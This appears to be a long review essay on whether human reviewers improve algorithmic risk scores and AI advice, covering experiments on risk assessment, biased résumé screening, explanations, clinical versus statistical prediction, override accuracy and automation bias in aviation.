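| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score, with the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Software alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Green and Chen found no condition in which participants could reliably judge their own accuracy or the software's. Telling participants the outcomes, the most obvious remedy, made their predictions worse than showing them only the score. A released defendant either breaks the terms or doesn't, and after the first case many participants began to predict as if they had to name the outcome rather than estimate its probability. The share of predictions of exactly 0% nearly doubled for defendants and nearly tripled for loans. Participants apparently treated a single outcome as if it could prove a forecast wrong, which is impossible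 for a forecast such as 30%.

The group that predicted first did best, and even its initial predictions were better than those of people who never saw a score. Seeing the software's estimates for earlier cases seems to have taught them something about the task, but they did not learn how good the software was. In this group, for both defendants and loans, the more accurate the software had been on someone's cases, the lower that person tended to rate it.

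This counts against the claim that advice is useful only to a reviewer who understands it. People who couldn't judge the score still made better predictions with it than people who didn't have it, so augmentation occurred without the first condition being met. But they couldn't reliably tell when to depart from the score, and their departures tended to make the predictions worse. The participants were all members of the public, not judges or loan officers, but professionals can also be badly wrong about error rates. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

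### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommender

A reviewer who can't estimate a score's accuracy might still notice that it keeps favouring the same kind of person. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* by having 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models that preferred candidates of particular races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the participants were American, they screened for 16 jobs ranging from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, and the level of bias varied.

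Without AI advice, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. According to *BiasLab*'s summary of the study, people with a biased recommender chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. HCAMag reports that they also copied moderate bias. Participants seem to have resisted severe bias slightly, but HR Dive reports that they still followed the suggestions about 90% of the time.

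The bias was simulated, but real models can be strongly biased too. *BiasLab* cites an earlier audit in which language models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases.

Because the résumés came from equally qualified candidates, an employer would lose nothing by choosing the recommended one, and a recruiter could defend any single choice. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people would follow the software when it recommended a clearly worse candidate. It does show how easily software can sway a choice between equally good candidates, and employers who receive hundreds of good applications face many choices that are nearly as close.

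In that situation the unfairness lies in the pattern of choices, which one recruiter may not see. Suppose a recommender repeatedly chooses between equally good candidates from groups A and B, and picks A 70% of the time. A recruiter with five posts to fill has about a 53% chance of seeing A recommended four or five times. But a fair recommender would do the same about 19% of the time, so she couldn't be confident that anything was wrong. Her employer, looking at 500 recommendations, would see about 350 for group A, compared with about 250 from a fair recommender. It could detect this by counting recommendations, without waiting to learn how anyone performed in the job.

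Reviewers do catch some errors. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of the Allegheny tool's mistakes. But noticing that one family's score looks wrong is different from noticing a bias across hundreds of cases. An employer that expects its recruiters to detect that kind of bias is relying on the people with the least data.

### Explanations

Developers often try to help reviewers by explaining each score, for example by listing the facts that raised or lowered it, but early results were discouraging. Green cites Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations made people trust even wrong recommendations more. He also describes an experiment in which explanations with no basis in the software's calculations had the same effect, and another in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

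In Green and Chen's second experiment, the explanation listed the features that had notably raised or lowered the score. Green and Chen hoped this might stop people from counting those features twice. Predictions were no more accurate than with the score alone, and people still treated black and white defendants differently. The explanations helped people judge when to trust the score for loans, where they relied on it more when it was more accurate, but misled them for defendants, where they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

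Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested one reason explanations so often fail. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. They had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve.

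This fits the older results reasonably well, because a list of influential features rarely gives a reviewer anything to check. Suppose the caseworker reads that a claim is red because the claimant is self-employed, under 35 and has moved twice. She knows why the score is high, but she is no closer to knowing whether this claimant is committing fraud. If the explanation instead shows the income on the claim form next to the income on the payslip, she can see in a few seconds whether they match. She can also see if the software has misread one of them.

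Many predictions can't be checked in this way. A reviewer can trace a route through a maze to see whether it is correct, but can't check in advance whether a defendant will come to court next month. For such predictions, an explanation can at most expose a wrong input, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else. This is useful, but it will correct only the scores that rest on bad data.

Newer work hasn't solved this problem. In the 2026 used-car experiment, seeing that the AI's two assessments agreed only made people more willing to follow it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 older studies. It found that explanations were associated with poor joint results when people got no feedback on outcomes, and tended to be associated with better results when they did. None of those studies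 had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain this finding.

### Showing how uncertain the score is

Showing reviewers a probability instead of a label removes some of the problems with categories, but it doesn't give them the judgement they lack. Green and Chen's participants saw percentages from a well-calibrated score, and their changes still made those percentages worse. Displaying an AI's confidence also didn't produce synergy in the pooled studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed.

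A range would show how uncertain a score is, which a single percentage does not. The caseworker who sees "30%, based on 10 similar claims" knows to look for more evidence before sending anyone to a claimant's home. But she has to know how to use the range, and if every claim came with a wide one, it would soon stop being useful as a warning.

Gitau favours *selective prediction*, in which the software gives no answer when its confidence is too low and passes the case to a specialist. Suppose the software examines 100 cells, of which 80 are clear and 20 are borderline. It classifies 76 of the clear cells correctly but only 11 of the borderline ones, or 87 in total. If a specialist takes over the borderline cells and gets 14 right, the total rises to 90. If the specialist also gets only 11 right, the total stays at 87, but the doctor at least knows which cells were borderline.

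Selective prediction, in which the software refers doubtful cases to the reviewer, spares her from guessing which answers are unreliable, but it leaves more work for whoever tests the software. An overconfident model gives high probabilities to some wrong answers, so it won't refer those cases. The reviewer may then trust those answers more than before, because she assumes the software would have sent her anything doubtful. Selective prediction therefore depends on good calibration, which someone has to check against real outcomes.

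### Training reviewers on the errors

If reviewers can't discover a score's faults by using it, they can be told about them. Green concludes that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, citing research in which people kept deferring to automated systems after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. For the benefits office, a reduction might still be well worth an afternoon's training.

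The effect of training depends largely on what it teaches. HR Dive reports that bias in the résumé study fell by 13% among people who first took an implicit association test, a timed exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations with particular groups. The test directs people's attention to their own prejudices but doesn't teach them about biases in the software. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and colleagues that comes closer to the first condition. Explaining an AI's weaknesses to people improved their joint performance with it, although they were controlling a changing system rather than reviewing cases.

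Practice with feedback looks more promising in Berger and colleagues' account than in Green and Chen's experiment. The typical study that Berger and colleagues re-analysed had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no information about outcomes, so it is weak evidence that people can't learn. In three studies with data for every trial, participants came to side with a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

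Differences in the kind of outcome probably explain much of the conflict. If someone labels a photograph and then learns the right answer, she knows whether the AI was right. If she sees a 30% risk score and the defendant comes to court, she learns almost nothing about the score's accuracy. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Feedback on risk scores is usually both noisy and delayed, and there is often none at all about people whom nobody investigates.

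An office could get round this by giving reviewers feedback on many cases at once. Each month it could tell the caseworker that, of the last 200 red claims with known outcomes, 60 were fraudulent, and give separate rates for self-employed and other claimants. These figures are easy to understand, and she could learn from them what 30% means, which she can't learn from a single case. None of these experiments tested such a report, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would work.

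One objection to training people on a known fault is that the office could fix the fault instead. If a red label means different things for different groups, printing the right number beside each claim is safer than relying on every caseworker to remember the difference. Green similarly argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without a significant number of human overrides, they should improve it, or stop using it if they can't.

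That is the better policy where the office can do it. But the office may not have the right to alter a supplier's software, and separate adjustments for particular groups can be controversial. Repairs also take time. If the caseworker discovers the duplicate-address fault in March and the supplier corrects it in June, the claimants' protection for those three months depends on whether she and her colleagues know about it.

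## The second condition: weighing what the score leaves out

The second condition requires the reviewer to weigh facts that nobody recorded, along with the costs and values that no prediction includes. A claimant may have explained her finances on the telephone, or the caseworker may have noticed something during a visit. The score would still leave out these facts even if the supplier corrected the duplicate-address fault and the office printed a more accurate percentage beside each claim.

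### The professor with the broken leg

The standard example comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with simple formulas. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the estimate to nearly zero, even though the table is right about his Fridays in general. A *broken-leg case* is one where a fact missing from the software's input makes its prediction wrong.

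Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice something unusual that a formula would miss, but he wanted somebody to count how often such hunches were right. If a clinician had previously done worse than the formula when he thought a patient was different, Meehl advised ignoring him when he said so again. According to the encyclopaedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, Meehl expected a poor record because mental health professionals rarely have a fact as clear as a broken leg.

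Suppose Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays, and a friend tries to predict whether he will go each week. If she always predicts that he will, she is right 90 times. He has a broken leg on two of the ten Fridays he stays at home, so if she changes only those two predictions, she is right 92 times. But suppose she also changes eight others, because it is raining or he looks tired, and he goes anyway on seven of them. Those seven mistakes outweigh the three exceptions she caught, so she is right only 86 times, fewer than if she had always predicted that he would go.

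Meehl's book described an early experiment with a similar result. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Melton had 14 counsellors predict the first-year grades of 543 college students. A formula predicted the same grades from only a test score and the student's rank at high school. The counsellors had both of those as well as further test results, a personal questionnaire and an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven of them were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were not significantly better.

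When counsellors knew the formula's prediction, they still tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant. But the poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table, so for them it was a form of human augmentation.

Later studies also found that people gain little from extra information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies that compared human judgement with formulas. In most of them the people had more information than the formula, and the formula never had more than the people, yet the people were clearly more accurate in only eight. Meehl thought that therapists had some abilities no formula could match, because they are human, like their clients, but that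 prediction was a poor way to show them.

Most of these studies compared people's judgements with a formula's and did not ask people to start from the formula's output. A counsellor who combines an interview with nineteen other facts in her head may use the interview well but still judge less accurately than the formula, because she combines the other facts badly. The results therefore do not show whether she would do better by starting from the score and adjusting it only for what she learned in the interview.

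Recht explains why she needs that extra fact. Suppose 100 claims have identical records and 30 of them are fraudulent. Someone predicts a probability p for each and, as in Green and Chen's experiments, her penalty is the square of her error. Her average penalty is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²,

which is smallest when p = 0.3. As long as the records are all she has, nobody can beat a formula that gives every claim 30%. She can do better only if she knows something outside the records that helps to separate the 30 from the 70, or if the formula's 30% was wrong to begin with.

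### Adding a fact to a score

There is an exact way to combine a score with a new fact. It uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A red claim has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The caseworker multiplies these odds by the fact's *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(fact | fraud, score) ÷ P(fact | honest, score).

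The ratio compares how common the fact is among fraudulent claims and among honest ones, counting only claims with that score.

Suppose a claim is red because the claimant's income doubled for one month, and she produces a letter showing that the extra money was a redundancy payment. Among the 100 red claims, 3 of the 30 fraudulent claimants (10%) and 42 of the 70 honest ones (60%) could produce such a letter. The likelihood ratio is 10/60, or 1/6, so the odds of fraud fall from 3/7 to 3/7 × 1/6 = 1/14. Of the 45 claimants who could produce a letter, 3 are fraudulent, so the chance of fraud is 6.7%. This is below the 10% threshold for a phone check, so the caseworker can leave the claim alone.

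Now suppose the software already reads employment records and lowers the score for anyone who has just lost a job. Across all claims, honest claimants are still six times as likely as fraudulent ones to have a redundancy letter. But most honest claimants with a letter are no longer red, and the rest are red because of something else on their claims. Among red claims, 28 of the 70 honest claimants have a letter, against 6 of the 30 fraudulent ones, so the letter is only twice as common among the honest and the right ratio is 1/2. The new odds of fraud are 3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14, a chance of 17.6%.

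| What the score already reflects | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fraud | Phone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the redundancy | 1/6 | 6.7% | No |
| Part of it | 1/2 | 17.6% | Yes |
| All of it | 1 | 30% | Yes |

A caseworker who uses 1/6 when the right ratio is 1/2 counts part of the redundancy twice and skips a call she should have made. With the earlier losses of 1 for a needless call and 9 for a missed fraud, skipping the call for all 34 of these claimants loses 54, while calling them all loses 28.

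Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment made the same mistake in the other direction when weighing defendants' previous arrests. The caseworker can avoid this mistake only if she has the list of inputs, so the second condition depends partly on the first.

Two new facts can also overlap with each other. If the claimant's sister confirms the redundancy, the caseworker might apply a second ratio of 1/2, which lowers the chance of fraud to 9.7%, just below the threshold. But if the sister only knows what the claimant told her, her word adds nothing, and the chance stays at 17.6%.

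The calculation also shows how strong a fact has to be. To bring a red claim below 10%, the fact must be almost four times as common among honest red claimants as among fraudulent ones. To justify stopping payment at the 90% threshold, it must be 21 times as common among fraudulent red claimants as among honest ones. A broken leg is much stronger evidence than almost anything a claimant says on the telephone. If it lowers the chance that Glotz goes out on a Friday from 90% to 1%, it must be 891 times as common on Fridays when he stays in as on Fridays when he goes out.

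Caseworkers seldom know these ratios, but the office can estimate some of them from past cases. Grove and Meehl suggest adding to the formula the kinds of facts that experts say they used when they beat it, and they would allow an expert's own rating as an input. They think tracking the predictions takes little work, because staff already make them and someone only has to record which were right. An office that did this would leave its reviewers to weigh the facts too rare or odd for a form, such as the amputee's lack of foot problems.

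### Testing whether a reviewer knows anything extra

A reviewer who has useful facts that the software lacks should be able to distinguish between cases with the same score. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea as a test. In the benefits office, somebody could take 100 claims with a score of exactly 30% and ask the caseworker to pick the 20 that worry her most. If she has no information beyond the score, about 6 of the 20 will be fraudulent. If 14 are, she knows something that isn't in the score, because every claim had the same one.

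Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to the emergency room of a large hospital system. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts to estimate who will need treatment in hospital, and the recommended threshold for admission is a score of 2.

At most values of the score in a random 80% of the data, the doctors' choices predicted which patients with the same score would suffer a serious complication or other adverse event. This was true for high scores and for scores just above and just below the threshold, where a doctor's opinion is most likely to change what happens.

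This result shows that the doctors know something the score doesn't convey, but a better formula might have extracted the same information from the same nine facts. Alur and colleagues therefore also compared patients whose nine facts were identical. No formula that uses only those facts can tell such patients apart, so a doctor who does must be using something else. The doctors' choices seemed informative in this comparison too, but the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, averaging just over four patients each, and groups that small can't show for which kinds of patients the choices were informative.

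Their solution lies between the two comparisons. They choose a family of formulas that the hospital could realistically use, then group patients whom no formula in that family can usefully tell apart. In their notation, X is a patient's recorded facts, Y is the outcome and f is any formula in the family. A group S qualifies if

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

for every f, where α is a small number. This means that within the group no formula's predictions rise and fall with the outcomes to any useful degree. With formulas that ask up to three yes/no questions in a row, they could reduce more than 5,000 possible patient profiles to seven groups. The doctors' judgements still added information.

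This test is fairer than a straight contest of accuracy, because a reviewer who is less accurate overall than the software can still pass if she knows something valuable. But passing doesn't show that she improves decisions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the test, calls passing a necessary condition for people and software to complement each other, and notes that someone must still find a way to use what the expert knows. A hospital might ask for a doctor's opinion only in the groups where it has proved informative, and follow the score elsewhere. Doctors who can override the score whenever they like may see as many false exceptions as Glotz's friend did.

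### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study what reviewers do when a score is wrong, which the emergency-room data don't show. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be taken from home or that somebody would report the family again. If the part of the score that predicted removal reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to open one.

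The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the workers had been seeing scores based on incorrect information. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which the worker had a real choice.

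The workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the county introduced it, probably because the number of investigators was fixed, but they chose different reports to investigate. Among reports that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, they investigated 58% before August 2016 and 71% afterwards.

The workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. If they had, two reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families tended to agree with these choices. They opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low,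 compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

Workers were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports labelled mandatory by mistake, only somewhat less often than the 66% they investigated among all reports with that label. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to what workers did. This may be because dismissing a report about a child in danger is so much worse than making a needless visit, or because workers did not want to ask a supervisor for permission.

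This is good evidence that reviewers can weigh what a score leaves out. The workers apparently did so without meeting the first condition, because they don't seem to have known about the fault. But the missing facts were unusually easy to find. The workers had heard the telephone call, and they could open the county's records, which held the correct figures where the software had read zeros. They had also done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would look through the records in the same way. A caseworker who sees only a red label and a one-page summary has far less information.

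The study is also limited by its reliance on past records. The errors were not assigned at random, so the underestimated reports may have differed from the others in more than their scores. A "correct" score here means the one the software would have displayed without the fault, and that score can still be wrong about a family.

### Advisers who choose what to do

Reviewers often have to choose among several actions, and such a choice is harder to evaluate than a prediction. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University, which had randomly assigned 1,037 new students to either an intensive advising programme or ordinary advising. The 520 students in the programme had specially trained advisers, who used an early-warning system to see who was at risk of doing badly. Over four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings and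 recorded which of 20 actions they took at each, such as correcting a student's timetable or sending her to a careers office.

After four years, the programme's students had higher grades and about six more course credits on average, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial to find significant benefits.

Schechtman and colleagues adapted Alur and colleagues' test to see how much the advisers' own knowledge contributed. They asked whether, among students with similar recorded characteristics, an adviser's choice of action was related to how the student later did. The relationship was significant at the 5% level for five of the actions. They estimate that advisers plausibly used knowledge outside the data for about two in three of the actions they took. In their notes, the advisers mentioned facts of this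 kind, such as money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an action can change the outcome. If advisers had sent students to the careers office at random and the visits helped, those students would have done better than others with the same records. The action would have passed the test even though the advisers knew nothing special about the students. Schechtman and colleagues say that passing is necessary but not sufficient, and they prove that no amount of purely observational data could settle the matter. They also could not obtain the risk scores that the advisers had seen, so they tested the advisers against the recorded data instead. The programme's benefits are well established, but it is unclear how much the advisers' discretion contributed to them.

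### Reasons that are not predictions

A reviewer can fully accept a score and still not do what it seems to recommend. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that, besides the score, a hotline worker has to consider whether investigators are available and whether somebody visited the family recently. She may trust the score as a measure of risk but decide that something else matters more in this case. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) add that child-welfare algorithms generally don't account for scarce resources or legal constraints. The algorithms also focus on a family's problems at the expense of strengths that a caseworker could build on.

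In the benefits office, a claimant flagged red might be facing eviction on Monday. The caseworker may agree that the chance of fraud is 30%, but pay the rent now and check the claim next week. If the claim turns out to be fraudulent, this doesn't show the decision was wrong, since 30% of such claims were expected to be. The decision depended on how bad an eviction is compared with a month of wrongly paid rent.

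Recht similarly objects to evaluating doctors and judges only by their average accuracy. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that the evaluation doesn't measure, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. Recht is right that a count of correct predictions can't settle these cases. But a caseworker can also easily describe a weak hunch as compassion. The office could ask her to record whether she departed from the score because of a fact or because of a harm she wanted to avoid. It can later check whether the facts predicted anything and decide openly whether it agrees with her about the harms.

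### How many overrides have to be right

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a person who judges a yes-or-no case alone, sees an AI's judgement, and then makes a final decision. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the person on average, and that the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree. Where the only aim is to get the answer right, they prove that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right.

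When the person and the AI agree, or the person defers, the final decision is the AI's answer. So only overrides can make the pair's score differ from the AI's. Each right override adds one correct answer, and each wrong one removes one. If right overrides outnumber wrong ones, the pair scores higher than the AI alone. It also scores higher than the person alone, since the AI was already better than the person.

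An office can apply Meehl's warning by counting how many overrides were right. Glotz's friend made ten overrides, and only three were right, so she did worse than the table. When the person is more accurate than the AI, synergy depends instead on whether she is right more than half the time when she gives up her own answer for the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues compared their theory with seven sets of clinical data. In each, medical staff gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The percentages below come from their counts:

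| Task | Accuracy of person, AI, both together | Overrides that were right | Right answers given up for wrong advice | Right contrary advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76%, 80%, 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) | 21 of 223 (9%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |
| Heart traces | 59%, 70%, 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) | 12 of 83 (14%) | 102 of 173 (59%) |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73%, 83%, 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) | 75 of 485 (15%) | 649 of 1,025 (63%) |
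| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78%, 81%, 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) | 61 of 397 (15%) | 350 of 534 (66%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79%, 78%, 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83%, 80%, 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) | 141 of 635 (22%) | 345 of 519 (66%) |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77%, 73%, 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | 251 of 1,078 (23%) |

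In the first four tasks the AI was more accurate than the staff, fewer than half of the overrides were right, and there was no synergy. The knee MRI readers made 202 correct overrides and 238 wrong ones, so they were less accurate than the AI. They also departed 12 times from an answer they shared with the AI, which breaks the second assumption slightly and lowered their accuracy a little further. But the staff did better with the AI than without it in all four tasks. On the heart traces they improved from 59% to 66% even though most of their overrides were wrong. Augmentation therefore doesn't require a reviewer to be good at spotting exceptions.

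The last three tasks produced synergy, but in all of them the person was slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, so the rule about overrides isn't enough to explain it. For colorectal lesions, 79% of the overrides were right, which is why the pair beat the AI. For the pair to beat the endoscopists' own first answers, the endoscopists also had to accept the AI's advice when it was right. They switched to the AI's answer correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times. They also changed their minds in 418 cases where they and the AI had agreed, and 245 of those changes were improvements.

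Campagner and colleagues give a more general condition for synergy that covers such cases. Right overrides must outnumber wrong ones by more than the net loss from abandoning answers that the person and the AI shared. Right switches to the AI's answer must also outnumber wrong switches by more than that loss. In the colorectal data, abandoning shared answers produced a net gain, which made synergy easier to reach.

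Their explanation of the four failures is less convincing. They call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their table shows that the knee MRI readers did not defer to the AI especially often. Readers gave way in only 21 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and they refused to change in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. The other three failures were similar, with staff rejecting correct contrary advice between 59% and 66% of the time.

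The knee MRI counts also suggest that rejecting right advice mattered more than overreliance. The AI gave 1,242 right answers and the readers finished with 1,196. If the readers had kept all 21 right answers that they gave up, they would have reached 1,217, so removing overreliance altogether would still have left them below the AI. If they had instead accepted 47 of the 238 pieces of right advice that they rejected, they would have reached 1,243 and beaten it. The second figure is optimistic, because in practice readers who became more willing to accept advice would also accept more of the wrong advice.

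Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing people down, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But the readers in all seven studies had already committed to an answer first, and this may have contributed to the problem, since people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it. Evidence about when the AI had been right and they had been wrong would probably help readers like these more than slowing them down further.

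The data don't support very firm conclusions either way. In five of the seven tasks, including all four failures, researchers simulated the AI, so its mistakes may have been easier or harder to recognise than those of real software. The totals in the table also don't match the numbers of readers and cases in the text. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans would make 1,440 judgements, but the knee MRI column adds up to 1,548. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 spinal X-rays would make 84, but that column adds up to 288. Repeated readings might account for the differences, but the paper doesn't explain them. Only the colorectal total is close, at 10,580 against an expected 10,584.

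These studies are also limited in how far they apply to offices where the advice comes first. Every reader in them formed an opinion before seeing the advice and then had that opinion to defend. The caseworker sees the red label before she opens the claim, so she may never form an independent opinion that could conflict with it.

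## Automation bias: how it arises and how it is measured

A red label can mislead a caseworker even when the file contains evidence against it. Suppose the software misreads a payslip and labels an honest claim red. If the caseworker stops the payment without checking the payslip, she makes a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong automated advice. Now suppose the software does not label a fraudulent claim, although the income on the form plainly disagrees with the payslip. If she pays the claim because it has no label, she makes an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the software did not flag it.

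Automation bias can produce either error. Research on it began in aviation, where pilots can often check a computer's advice against their instruments.

### The engine fire

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes a simulator experiment in which flight crews dealt with an engine shutdown using either a traditional paper checklist or one of two electronic versions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots with the automated checklist followed its wrong advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With the traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

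Pilots chose the wrong engine 25% of the time without the automated advice, so the best estimate of how much the automated checklist increased this error is 50 percentage points, not the full 75%.

Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who read out the steps. They concluded that crews gather less information whenever a procedure becomes more automatic, whether or not a computer is involved. A procedure can become more automatic because a checklist reports the state of the aircraft for the crew, or because the crew knows the steps by heart. A caseworker who has processed thousands of paper forms could develop the same habit.

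### Eighty students and an unreliable assistant

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

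Skitka told the half of participants who had the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants could have caught all twelve errors by looking at the rest of the screen.

These are the average numbers of correct responses. Some of the figures for the aid's failures come from subtracting her error counts and subtotals:

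| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. One of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of them, and nine followed all six.

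Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published what appears to be the same experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and their abstract says that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. This was true only on the twelve events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students gave about five more correct responses, because the aid helped more often than it misled. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the unaided participants' advantage should set off "alarm bells".

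### Why people follow wrong advice

Alberdi et al (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people miss things when a system gives no alert. Organisations often respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. In the benefits office, a caseworker who never opened the payslip needs a different remedy from one who read it but trusted the system over their own judgement.

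Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the software without consulting evidence they could easily have checked. In the strong form, they know about contrary evidence and follow the software anyway.

The most direct explanation for the weak form is that checking takes effort. Skitka tested this with a task that required no checking. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. She told them how reliable each source was, varied those figures between questions, and asked which engine they would shut down.

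The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students answered similar questions about a car's warning system, and their average was −0.01. Skitka concluded that participants in the simulator had followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not check the gauges, rather than because they checked them and discounted what they saw.

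This supports the effort explanation but doesn't prove it. The students had both readings in front of them, with a percentage attached to each, and nothing else to do. They could weigh the two sources under those conditions, but a pilot whose computer has worked well for years might still discount a gauge. The averages also hide differences between students, since some leaned towards the computer in the plane scenario and others towards the gauges.

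People may also follow software because they think it is better than they are. In Skitka's simulator experiment, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). But they reported this belief after the flights, and it was partly correct, because the aid had made students more accurate overall.

Other results from the same students count against this explanation. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated 81%. They similarly underestimated how often its instructions were right. They therefore trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted, yet still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

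In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and members of the public to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched 12.1% of the time when the advice was attributed to an AI and 11.1% when it was attributed to an analyst. The cadets' rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and participants' trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. Much of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

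The belief that computers make better decisions probably matters more once people have seen the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in some early experiments, where all the relevant data were easy to see, people who held this belief were much more likely to follow advice that the data contradicted. When the data were harder to obtain, attention and effort mattered more. They also describe incidents in the 2003 Iraq War in which American Patriot missile crews fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had followed the system's classification even though they had noticed some of its displays were wrong.

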